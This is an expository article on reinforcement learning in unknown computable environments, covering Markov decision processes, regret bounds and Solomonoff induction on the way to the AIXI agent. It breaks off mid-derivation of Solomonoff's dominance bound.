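# Reward maximisation in unknown computable environments: decision theory beyond Markov decision processes

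## The problem: earning reward in an environment the agent does not know

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to maximise its total reward. Most of the field assumes that the agent faces a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action. General reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The environment may react to anything that has happened since the start, the agent may be unable to observe most of what matters, and a single mistake may do permanent damage. The theory assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment.

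The theory, called universal artificial intelligence, grew out of Marcus Hutter's work from 2000 onwards. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is the current textbook. The theory concerns ideal agents more than machines that anyone could build. Its guiding question, as worded in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, is what "would constitute rational behavior if computation weren't an issue".

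### The cycle of action and percept

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$. It then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Percepts come from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

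Everything that has happened before step $t$ makes up the history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. Two rules then determine how things unfold:

- A **policy** $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history.
- An **environment** $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each percept after each history and action.

The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent actually faces. Multiplying the two rules together, step by step, gives the probability of any whole history:

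$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Both rules take the full history as input, and in general no shorter summary is enough. Leike gives the example of a shopper in a supermarket, who cannot see what is missing from the kitchen and has to remember it.

The agent does not know $\mu$, but it has an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of candidate environments that contains $\mu$. The set-up also assumes that the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program playing chess, but not for a robot whose own computer is part of the world it acts on.

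### What "computable" means

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. Its head reads a symbol on an unlimited tape, writes another, and steps left or right according to a finite table of rules. It can still run any program that a laptop can run, only more slowly. Turing's thesis is that it can carry out every calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Hutter points out in his lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody can prove or refute this thesis, because words like "reasonable" and "intuitive" have no rigorous definition.

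An environment is computable if some program takes a history, an action, a percept and a tolerance, and always stops and outputs the percept's probability to within that tolerance. The definition requires only an approximation because a probability can have infinitely many decimals, which no program could print in full. A casino and a chess opponent running on a computer are both computable. An example of an uncomputable environment is one that gives reward 1 at step $t$ exactly when the agent correctly answers whether program number $t$ will ever stop running. This rule is well defined, but Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all programs, so no program can generate those rewards.

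There are several reasons to assume only that the environment is computable. Some restriction is necessary because, as Hutter notes in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, a class containing every conceivable environment leads at best to negative results. The environment must have some structure, and an agent that computes can only uncover computable structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, appeal instead to a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that the universe is computable, perhaps with random noise as an extra input. Leike argues from physics that quantum mechanics and general relativity, in their current form, are computable theories, and that a system of finite volume and energy holds finite information and changes state finitely many times per second.

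This is not a proof, because finite information in a finite region does not by itself exclude laws that no program captures over unlimited time. Still, the assumption is weak compared with the ones it replaces. Leike's thesis drops the standard assumptions that the agent needs no memory, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. The class of computable environments therefore includes ones with traps, which are situations with low reward from which the agent can never recover. The class is also countable, which is mathematically convenient, because programs are finite strings of symbols and can be listed one after another.

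### Value and the effective horizon

Over an endless life the sum of rewards may be infinite, which makes policies hard to compare. The usual cure is a discount function, a sequence of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots \geq 0$ with a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \ldots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is the expected discounted future reward, divided by that remaining weight:

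$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{k \geq t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\, r_k \mid h_{<t} \,\big]$$

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. Without it, all values would shrink towards zero as the agent aged, whatever the agent did.

In this definition the weight $\gamma_k$ is fixed for step $k$, no matter when the agent plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows what can go wrong when the weights change with the planning time. Its example is an agent that cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. The agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1 it plans to wait and collect the 2/3. At step 2 it also takes the 3/4 into account, so it waits again. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never collects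 a reward.

They also prove that geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, is the only rule based purely on delay that never produces such changes of plan. Consistency requires the weights used at one date to be proportional to those used at another. If weights depend only on delay, moving forward one step must then multiply them all by the same constant. The definition above instead ties the weights to fixed dates, which gives consistency for every discount function.

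The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps $k$ with $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon$, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight falls beyond those $k$ steps. The formulas below come from Leike's thesis, and the last two columns apply them with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Discounting | Weight $\gamma_t$ | Effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
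|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, $m = 1{,}000$ | $1/m$ up to step $m$, then 0 | $(m-t+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up | 811 | 1 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma^t$ | $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up | 230 | 230 |
| Power, $\beta = 2$ | $t^{-\beta}$ | about $(\varepsilon^{1/(1-\beta)}-1)\,t$ | about 900 | about 9,000 |

If the agent's lifetime is finite, its horizon shrinks as the end approaches. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays the same length, so the agent is as short-sighted after a million steps as at the start. Under power discounting it grows in proportion to the agent's age. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter argue for allowing such growth, partly because people tend to become less myopic as they get older.

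### Why a best policy exists

The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h)$ is the least upper bound of $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ over all policies, and sometimes no policy attains it. In the cashing-in game without discounting, leaving later always earns more than leaving earlier, but never leaving earns nothing. Policies can therefore achieve totals arbitrarily close to 1, but none achieves 1. The same can happen in a single step if there are infinitely many actions. If action number $n$ gives reward $1 - 1/n$, there is no best action.

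Bounded rewards, a summable discount and finite sets of actions and percepts rule this out. The proof in *Time Consistent Discounting* has two parts.

The first part shows that the space of policies is compact, where two policies count as close if they first differ at a late step. With finite sets, there are only finitely many histories of each length, so a deterministic policy can behave in only finitely many ways up to any given step. In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many must therefore agree on step 1, infinitely many of those must also agree on step 2, and so on. The behaviour they agree on at each step defines a limiting policy.

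The second part shows that value is a continuous function of the policy. If two policies agree on every step before $m$, their rewards can differ only from step $m$ onwards. Each reward is at most 1, so their values at step $t$ differ by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows because the weights have a finite sum. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so every environment has an optimal policy that is deterministic, though the argument gives no method for finding it.

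### Maximising and averaging in turn

Splitting the value into the next reward and everything after it gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If $h$ is the history before step $t$ and $r$ is the reward in percept $e$, the equation for the optimal value reads

$$V_\nu^*(h) = \max_{a}\;\sum_{e}\left(\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}\,r + \frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}\,V_\nu^*(hae)\right)\nu(e \mid ha)$$

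For a fixed policy $\pi$ the same equation holds with an average over $\pi$'s actions in place of the maximum.

In a Markov decision process, the last observation can replace $h$. States recur, and the agent can improve its estimate of each one at every visit. Here the whole history is the state. Because histories only get longer, every state occurs at most once in the agent's life, as Hutter remarks in the lecture slides. There is also no obvious general measure of similarity between histories, so the agent cannot readily learn from repetition.

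Substituting the equation into itself, over and over, gives an explicit formula known as expectimax. Up to a final step $m$ it is

$$V_\nu^{*}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(\gamma_t r_t + \ldots + \gamma_m r_m\right)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

and for an endless life one lets $m$ go to infinity. One can picture a tree in which the agent picks the best branch at its own turns and takes the average at the environment's turns. Maximising and averaging have to alternate in time order, because each action may depend on the percepts before it and on none of those after it.

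### A two-step example

An agent faces a machine with two buttons, L and R, and a lamp. It gets two presses, each with weight $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1/2$, and it knows exactly how the machine works. Pressing L first pays 0.3 and turns the lamp red. Pressing R first pays nothing and turns the lamp red with probability 0.6 or green with probability 0.4. The second press then pays, on average:

| First press and lamp | Second press L | Second press R | Better choice |
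|---|---|---|---|
| L, red | 0 | 0.3 | R, worth 0.3 |
| R, red | 0.9 | 0.1 | L, worth 0.9 |
| R, green | 0.3 | 0.7 | R, worth 0.7 |

After a first press of R, exactly one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The entries are each button's chance of giving 1. The lamp can be red in two situations that require different buttons, so the last observation is not enough to determine which button to press, and the machine is not Markov.

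The calculation works backwards from the maxima in the right-hand column. Starting with L gives $\tfrac12(0.3) + \tfrac12(0.3) = 0.30$. Starting with R gives $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7) = 0.41$. The optimal policy therefore gives up the certain 0.3, presses R, and chooses the second press according to the lamp.

The answer depends on the order of the maxima and averages. If the agent had to choose both presses in advance, which puts both maxima before both averages, its best choice would be R then L, worth $\tfrac12(0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3) = 0.33$. If it could see which button was about to give a reward, it would get 0.50. The true optimum lies between these two values.

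### Planning and learning

The agent was planning, since it knew the environment and only had to work out the policy. Hutter notes that this is possible in principle as long as $\mu$ is known and computable and all the sets and the lifespan are finite. In practice, the search quickly becomes very large. With two actions and ten possible percepts, a ten-step tree has $20^{10}$ branches, about ten trillion. Unlimited computing power would let exhaustive search solve chess and Go, but Leike stresses that the general reinforcement learning problem would still be hard.

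Adding a second machine to the example shows why. It looks identical to the first, but pressing R first jams it permanently and no further reward comes. The agent does not know which machine it has. On the first machine it should start with R, for a value of 0.41, and on the jamming one with L, for a value of 0.30. It can tell them apart only by pressing R, which on the jamming machine forfeits all further reward. Learning which machine it has therefore brings a conflict between exploration (acting to find out how the environment works) and exploitation (acting on what the agent already knows).

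Expectimax does not resolve the conflict, because it needs a single environment in which to compute expected reward and the agent has two candidates. We could give it a mixture $\xi$ of the candidates, each with a prior weight $w_\nu$, but the result would depend on the weights. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment $\mu \in \mathcal{M}$, and deliberately leaves open how to trade reward in one environment against reward in another. In the two-machine example, starting with L loses 0.11 in reward if the machine is sound, and starting with R loses 0.30 if it jams, so no policy is best on both.

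## 1957 to 1998: Markov decision processes and what they assume

In 1957, Richard Bellman gave sequential decisions their standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process, and most of reinforcement learning grew out of this model. The model's strongest results require that the agent sees everything relevant, that there are finitely many states, and that no mistake is permanent. General reinforcement learning drops all three assumptions.

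### Bandits, MDPs and POMDPs

The standard models are special cases of the history-based environment $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ and differ in how much of the history the next percept may depend on. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also presents them by starting from full dependence on the history and then adding restrictions.

The simplest case is the bandit, named after the one-armed bandits of casinos. There is nothing to observe, and the reward depends only on the lever the agent has just pulled:

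$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid a_t)$$

Even in a bandit problem, the agent must choose between the lever with the best record and one it has hardly tried. Leike notes that a crude rule is good enough in the long run. At step $t$, the agent pulls a random lever with probability $1/t$, and otherwise pulls the one with the best average reward so far. Research on bandits is mostly about finding rules that perform well sooner.

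In a Markov decision process (MDP), the last observation matters as well:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}a_t)$$

The observation is then usually called the state, because it contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the environment still has Markov states, but the agent sees only indirect evidence of them. From a hidden state $s_{k-1}$ and an action $a_k$, the environment draws a new hidden state and a percept with probability $P(s_k, e_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)$. The probability of a percept sequence, given the actions, is a sum over all the hidden paths that could have produced it:

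$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_1,\ldots,s_t}\;\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(s_k, e_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)$$

An MDP is a POMDP whose hidden state is the last observation. If we allow infinitely many hidden states, every environment is a POMDP, since the hidden state can be the whole history. The term therefore excludes some environments only if the number of states must be finite, as most authors assume.

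### Full observability: no need for memory

In an MDP, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation depends on the history only through the last observation. The best action therefore depends only on that observation and perhaps on the time. With geometric discounting, the equation is the same at every step, so the best action doesn't depend on the time either. An optimal policy is then a table with one action per state.

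A lock with two buttons, left and right, is a simple example of an environment whose state the agent cannot see. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its last three presses were left, right, left, and 0 otherwise. Its observation never changes.

A policy without memory can only press left with some fixed probability $p$ each time. Its expected reward per step, from the third press on, is

$$p \cdot (1-p) \cdot p = p^2(1-p)$$

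The derivative $2p - 3p^2$ is zero at $p = 2/3$, which gives $\tfrac49 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{4}{27}$, or about 0.15. Both deterministic policies without memory, always left and always right, earn nothing.

A policy that remembers its last press can alternate between the two buttons. From the third press on, every second press earns a reward, so the average reward is 1/2. No policy does better, because a rewarded press must come immediately after a right press, and right presses are never rewarded.

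The figure of 4/27 assumes that the policy ignores rewards as well as past actions. A policy that can see the last reward can press right after every reward and otherwise press left with probability $p$. This earns $p^2/(1+p+p^2)$ per step on average, which approaches 1/3 as $p$ approaches 1. At exactly $p = 1$, the policy never makes its first right press and earns nothing.

The loss can be much larger than in the lock. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and leads to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and changes nothing. The action that gives $R$ in one state gives $-R$ in the other. An agent that sees the state receives $R$ every time. The best deterministic policy without memory receives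 $R$ once and $-R$ forever after, while choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives 0 on average. Since $R$ can be any size, confusing two states can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large amount, and choosing at random can recover an arbitrarily large amount of that loss.

Singh and colleagues also studied standard learning algorithms in such problems, including Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. They showed that Q-learning still converges when it treats observations as states but that, unlike in an MDP, the values it converges to depend on how the agent behaved while learning.

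Searching directly for the best policy without memory is also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The paper adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (1998), Williams and Singh gave a practical reason to use them, which is that methods that reconstruct the hidden state are "notoriously expensive".

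If the agent knows the model, there is an exact way to reconstruct it. The agent keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of each hidden state given the history, and updates it after each action and percept:

$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; \sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,P(s', e_t \mid s, a_t)$$

The belief contains everything the agent needs to act optimally, so the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea from Karl Johan Åström in 1965 to Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998. But even a POMDP with only two hidden states can have infinitely many beliefs.

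Full observability makes planning much easier to compute. According to *On the Computability of AIXI (2015)*, planning in a known finite MDP takes time polynomial in its size. For POMDPs with an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether some policy reaches a given value.

Leike points out that an MDP also cannot include a second learning agent, unless the observation reveals everything that agent has learned. A learning agent's behaviour is not Markov, because its next action depends on more than the last percept.

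### Finitely many states: estimates that improve

With finitely many states, an agent that acts for long enough must return to some of them. Each time it takes an action in a state, it gets another sample of what that action does there, and after $n$ samples the typical error in an estimated probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

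The lock has only three relevant situations: the last press was left, the last two presses were left then right, or neither. If a display showed which one applied, the lock would be an MDP with three states and two actions, and an agent could learn it quickly.

Other environments have no such short summary. Suppose the environment shows a random bit at every step, and at step $2k$ it pays 1 if the agent repeats the bit from step $k$. A few lines of code and a source of random bits can run it. To collect every reward, the agent must remember all the bits from the most recent half of the steps so far. At step 40 that is about 20 bits, which can take about a million different values. This number grows without limit, so no finite MDP or POMDP describes the environment.

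A finite MDP may also have too many states for an agent to learn about each one separately. Most games for the Atari 2600 console are MDPs if one observation consists of the last four video frames. The console has 128 bytes of memory, so there are at most $256^{128}$ states, about $10^{308}$, and an agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. Learning systems for these games use neural networks to generalise from similar screens, but Leike notes that no convergence guarantee was known for such networks.

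### The history as the state

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) makes any environment Markov by treating each complete history as a state. From the state $h$, action $a$ leads to the state $hae$ with probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$. The new state contains the old one, so nothing earlier can add information. Bellman's equation then applies without assuming that the environment is observable or that its rules stay the same over time.

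This is enough for planning, since expectimax never needs to visit a state twice. But when the agent has to learn, it gets only one sample per state because histories never recur, so the $1/\sqrt{n}$ argument does not apply. The lock has over a million possible histories after 20 presses, although three states would be enough to describe it. An agent that treated each history as unrelated to the others would never learn that left, right, left always produces a reward.

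Gazi and colleagues also note that in practical systems the full history always works as a state but may be too large to use. An agent can learn from different histories only if something connects them. A prior over environments does this, because one program predicts what happens after many histories. Hutter later pursued another option, which is to group histories into a smaller number of states.

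### No traps: recovery from mistakes

Several conditions rule out permanent damage, and they differ in how much they leave to the agent.

An MDP is ergodic if every policy takes the agent from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, so the agent cannot avoid any part of the environment, however badly it behaves. Even the lock with its display fails this strong condition, because an agent that always presses left never sees the other two situations.

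An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other in finite expected time. The lock meets this condition. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, give the usual definition of weakly communicating, which also allows states that the agent is bound to leave for good whatever it does. An example is a game with a compulsory tutorial that the player can never replay. (Leike uses "weakly communicating" for what they call communicating.)

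Traps violate all of these conditions. One example is the earlier machine that jams permanently if the agent starts with R. The agent can't learn from experience to avoid this trap, because it can only discover the trap by starting with R.

In Atari games, losing returns the player to the start. Leike observes that a learning system therefore has little reason to explore carefully, and that current algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them. A robot that drives off a cliff, by contrast, cannot start again. His thesis later replaces the finite-state conditions with recoverability, a condition that also applies to histories.

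### What the assumptions prove together

With all three assumptions in place, one can say how quickly an agent learns. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent loses over $T$ steps because it did not know the environment at the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho^* - r_t)$$

Here $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves. In a weakly communicating MDP it is the same from every starting state.

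The bounds depend on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, and a measure of how long mistakes take to undo. One such measure is the diameter $D$, the expected number of steps on the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. Another is the span, the largest difference in total reward between two starting states when the agent plays optimally from both. The span is never larger than the diameter. The lock with a display has $D = 2$ and span 1, since an agent starting in the worst state collects exactly one reward fewer than an agent starting in the best.

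In 2008 Peter Auer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, and their own algorithm came within a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$ of this. The current bound of Zamir and colleagues, up to constants and logarithms, is

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\text{span} \cdot S \cdot A \cdot T}\;+\;\text{terms that grow at most logarithmically in } T$$

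The average loss per step therefore falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. For the lock, the main term is $\sqrt{6T}$. After a million presses, that is about 2,400 lost rewards, against an optimal total of 500,000.

The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, larger for actions it has tried less often, and solves the Bellman equation with these bonuses included. The agent takes the action with the highest resulting value. If the action is good, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is not, the count rises and the bonus shrinks.

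Earlier algorithms reached the same leading term, but sometimes only after very many steps. Zamir and colleagues calculate that the previous practical method needed about $\text{span}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps before its guarantee became optimal, which is about $10^{25}$ presses for the three-state lock. Their algorithm, if given the span in advance, needs about $\text{span}\cdot S^3A$ steps, or 54 presses. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and they describe guarantees more than actual performance.

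Sample complexity measures something else: how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, except with a small failure probability $\delta$. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled the answer, up to constant factors, for algorithms that sample every action in every state equally often:

$$\text{samples needed} \;\approx\; \frac{S \cdot A \cdot D}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

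For geometric discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $D$ once we scale values to lie between 0 and 1. In both cases, the number of samples needed is the number of state-action pairs times a time scale, divided by the squared error. This result assumes a simulator that the agent can set to any state, which an agent with a single life does not have.

Restarts also help limit regret. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied MDPs that restart after each episode and give a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Their regret bound over $K$ episodes is $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$, up to logarithms, however long the episodes are. The first term is the regret an agent would have even if its actions had no effect on later states. With three states and two actions, though, the second term is larger for about the first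 460 million episodes.

Finite MDPs are a simple model, but the results on their basic limits are recent. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that these limits remained open for decades, and that researchers have settled them only for several major variants.

### Where the bounds break down

These formulas give no useful guarantee when histories are treated as states. The number of states $S$ is then infinite. Even if we count only the states an agent visits, there are $T$ of them in $T$ steps, so $\sqrt{DSAT}$ is at least $T$, and regret can never exceed $T$ anyway because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The diameter $D$ is also infinite, because no policy leads from a longer history back to a shorter one.

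The span can stay finite even when the states are histories. In the lock, the reward still to come depends only on the last two presses, so the span is 1. The problem there is the number of states. In environments with traps, the span can be infinite as well, because an agent may keep earning more from one starting point than from another forever.

In some environments even $\rho^*$ is undefined. Suppose the reward is 1 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 and 3, 1 at steps 4 to 7, 0 at steps 8 to 15, and so on, whatever the agent does. The average reward keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and never converges. A very short program generates these rewards, so this environment is computable.

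One way out is to change the benchmark. Zamir and colleagues also bound a quantity called $\gamma$-regret, which compares each reward with the optimal discounted value from the state the agent has actually reached:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*(s_t) - r_t\big)$$

This can grow more slowly than $T$ even in an MDP with traps, because once the agent has broken the machine, the best possible value is 0, so earning 0 counts as no loss. Asymptotic optimality in unrestricted environments has the same feature, since it also compares the agent with the best policy from its current history.

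### Bayesian control of unknown Markov systems

Well before these bounds existed, researchers considered agents that plan their own learning. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control, in which a control signal both steers the system and tests how it responds. A pilot who holds the stick still, for example, does not learn how the aircraft responds to it.

Bellman and others gave this a Bayesian form. The agent starts with a prior over the unknown probabilities and treats its current beliefs as part of the state. Suppose one lever always pays 0.55, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability $\theta$ that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one pull left, the known lever is better, because the unknown one pays only 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, the agent can try the unknown lever first. After a success, its estimate of $\theta$ rises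 to 2/3 and it pulls the same lever again. After a failure, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it switches. The expected total is

$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

which is slightly more than the 1.10 from pulling the known lever twice. Nobody added an exploration bonus. The agent explores because the information is worth more than it costs.

An agent in an unknown MDP can count how often each action in each state led to each next state. With a standard prior, the current state and these counts summarise the history completely, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of every transition between such summaries. The original problem therefore becomes a known MDP with a larger set of states. James Martin worked out this approach in a 1967 book, and Michael Duff named the result a Bayes-adaptive MDP in 2002.

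The counts only go up, so these enlarged states never recur either. There are far fewer of them than histories, though, because their number grows as a power of $t$, with an exponent of up to $S^2A$, rather than exponentially. Exact planning is still infeasible except in tiny problems and some special cases. One such case is the discounted bandit with independent levers, for which John Gittins showed in the 1970s that one can calculate a score for each lever separately and pull the one with the highest score.

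An agent that acts optimally under its prior can still fail in the true environment, even in a bandit, the simplest of the models. Under geometric discounting, a long enough run of failures makes the agent in the example switch to the known lever. Pulling that lever gives no information about $\theta$, so the agent never switches back, even if $\theta$ is really 0.9.

### Learning a summary of the history

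An agent that isn't given a suitable state can try to learn one. Kar and colleagues give the agent a memory $z_t$ with a fixed, finite number of possible values. After each observation, the agent updates its memory based on the old memory, the last action and the observation, then chooses an action based on the new memory alone. Both the memory update and the choice of action may be random, and both depend on adjustable parameters $\theta$.

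Earlier methods typically trained the memory to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues train it only to increase reward, arguing that prediction may require more memory than acting well. In the lock example, predicting the rewards for every possible sequence of presses takes three memory values, but earning the maximum reward takes two, because the agent only has to remember which button it pressed last.

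Their main theorem shows how to adjust the parameters without a model of the environment. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the joint probability of the new memory and action, and let $R_{t:H}$ be the total reward from step $t$ to the end of an episode of $H$ steps. The gradient of the expected total reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\right]$$

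The proof starts from the probability of a whole episode, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms may depend on the entire history but not on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. The algorithm makes a memory update or an action more likely when high reward followed it.

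The experiments used five small tasks, each with important information hidden from the agent. In one, the agent balances a pole while seeing only velocities, not positions. In another, it finds its way through a maze of 11 states that produce only 7 different observations. After a million training steps, the method's average reward over ten runs was higher than that of two versions of a prediction-based method on all five tasks, though its results fluctuated more during training.

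The accompanying guarantee, that the average squared gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ updates, is much weaker than a regret bound. The parameters approach a region where small changes no longer help, but that region need not contain a good policy. In the lock, suppose the memory is a coin toss unrelated to the past, and the agent presses left with probability 2/3 whatever the memory holds. Changing only the memory's update rule has no effect because the actions ignore the memory, and the agent also gains nothing from changing only the action rule, since the memory carries no information. The gradient is therefore zero, and the agent earns 4/27 per step.

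## 1964 to 2000: From predicting unknown sequences to AIXI

An agent that never sees the same history twice can still learn, as long as its prior connects different histories. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a prior that does this for every pattern a computer can produce. He used it for a simpler problem, predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the prior to environments that respond to actions and used it in the expectimax formula to define AIXI, the agent at the centre of the theory.

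### Predicting with every program at once

Bits $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ arrive one at a time, and a predictor must give the probability of the next one. Solomonoff's method treats the sequence as the output of a random program. A universal Turing machine $U$ reads program bits from one tape and writes output bits on another, and it can never erase a bit it has written. A fair coin decides every program bit. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$:

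$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U(p) = x*$ means that its output starts with $x$. The coin produces a particular program of 20 bits with probability $2^{-20}$. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only programs that would no longer produce $x$ without their last bit. Dividing two of these probabilities gives a prediction:

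$$\xi(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\xi(x_{1:t+1})}{\xi(x_{1:t})}$$

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only two programs matter. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 25 bits long, prints 01 five times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has $2^5 = 32$ times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If a 0 arrives, the longer program is discarded. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the two parts of this method to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

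The weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ come from treating the two values of each program bit as equally likely. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate this with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code first separates vegetables from fruit, then apples from oranges, so indifference at each choice gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one letter per object gives each 1/3, so indifference determines a prior only after someone has chosen a language.

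The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. The same measure applies to anything a program can describe. For a probability distribution $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. No program can compute $K$ in general, but a search for ever shorter programs approaches it from above.

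Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, counts Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin as independent founders of this theory of complexity. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the precise framework around 1970.

### Dominance and the error bound

Solomonoff's prior works because it never gives a string much less probability than any computable distribution does. To see why, take any other machine $T$, and let $\lambda_T(x)$ be the probability that its output starts with $x$ when its program is random. Since $U$ is universal, there is some prefix $q$ that makes it imitate $T$: program $qp$ on $U$ has the same output as program $p$ on $T$. Every program for $T$ therefore has a counterpart in the sum for $\xi$ that is longer by $\ell(q)$ bits, which gives

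$$\xi(x) \;\geq\; \sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(p)} \;=\; 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\lambda_T(x)$$

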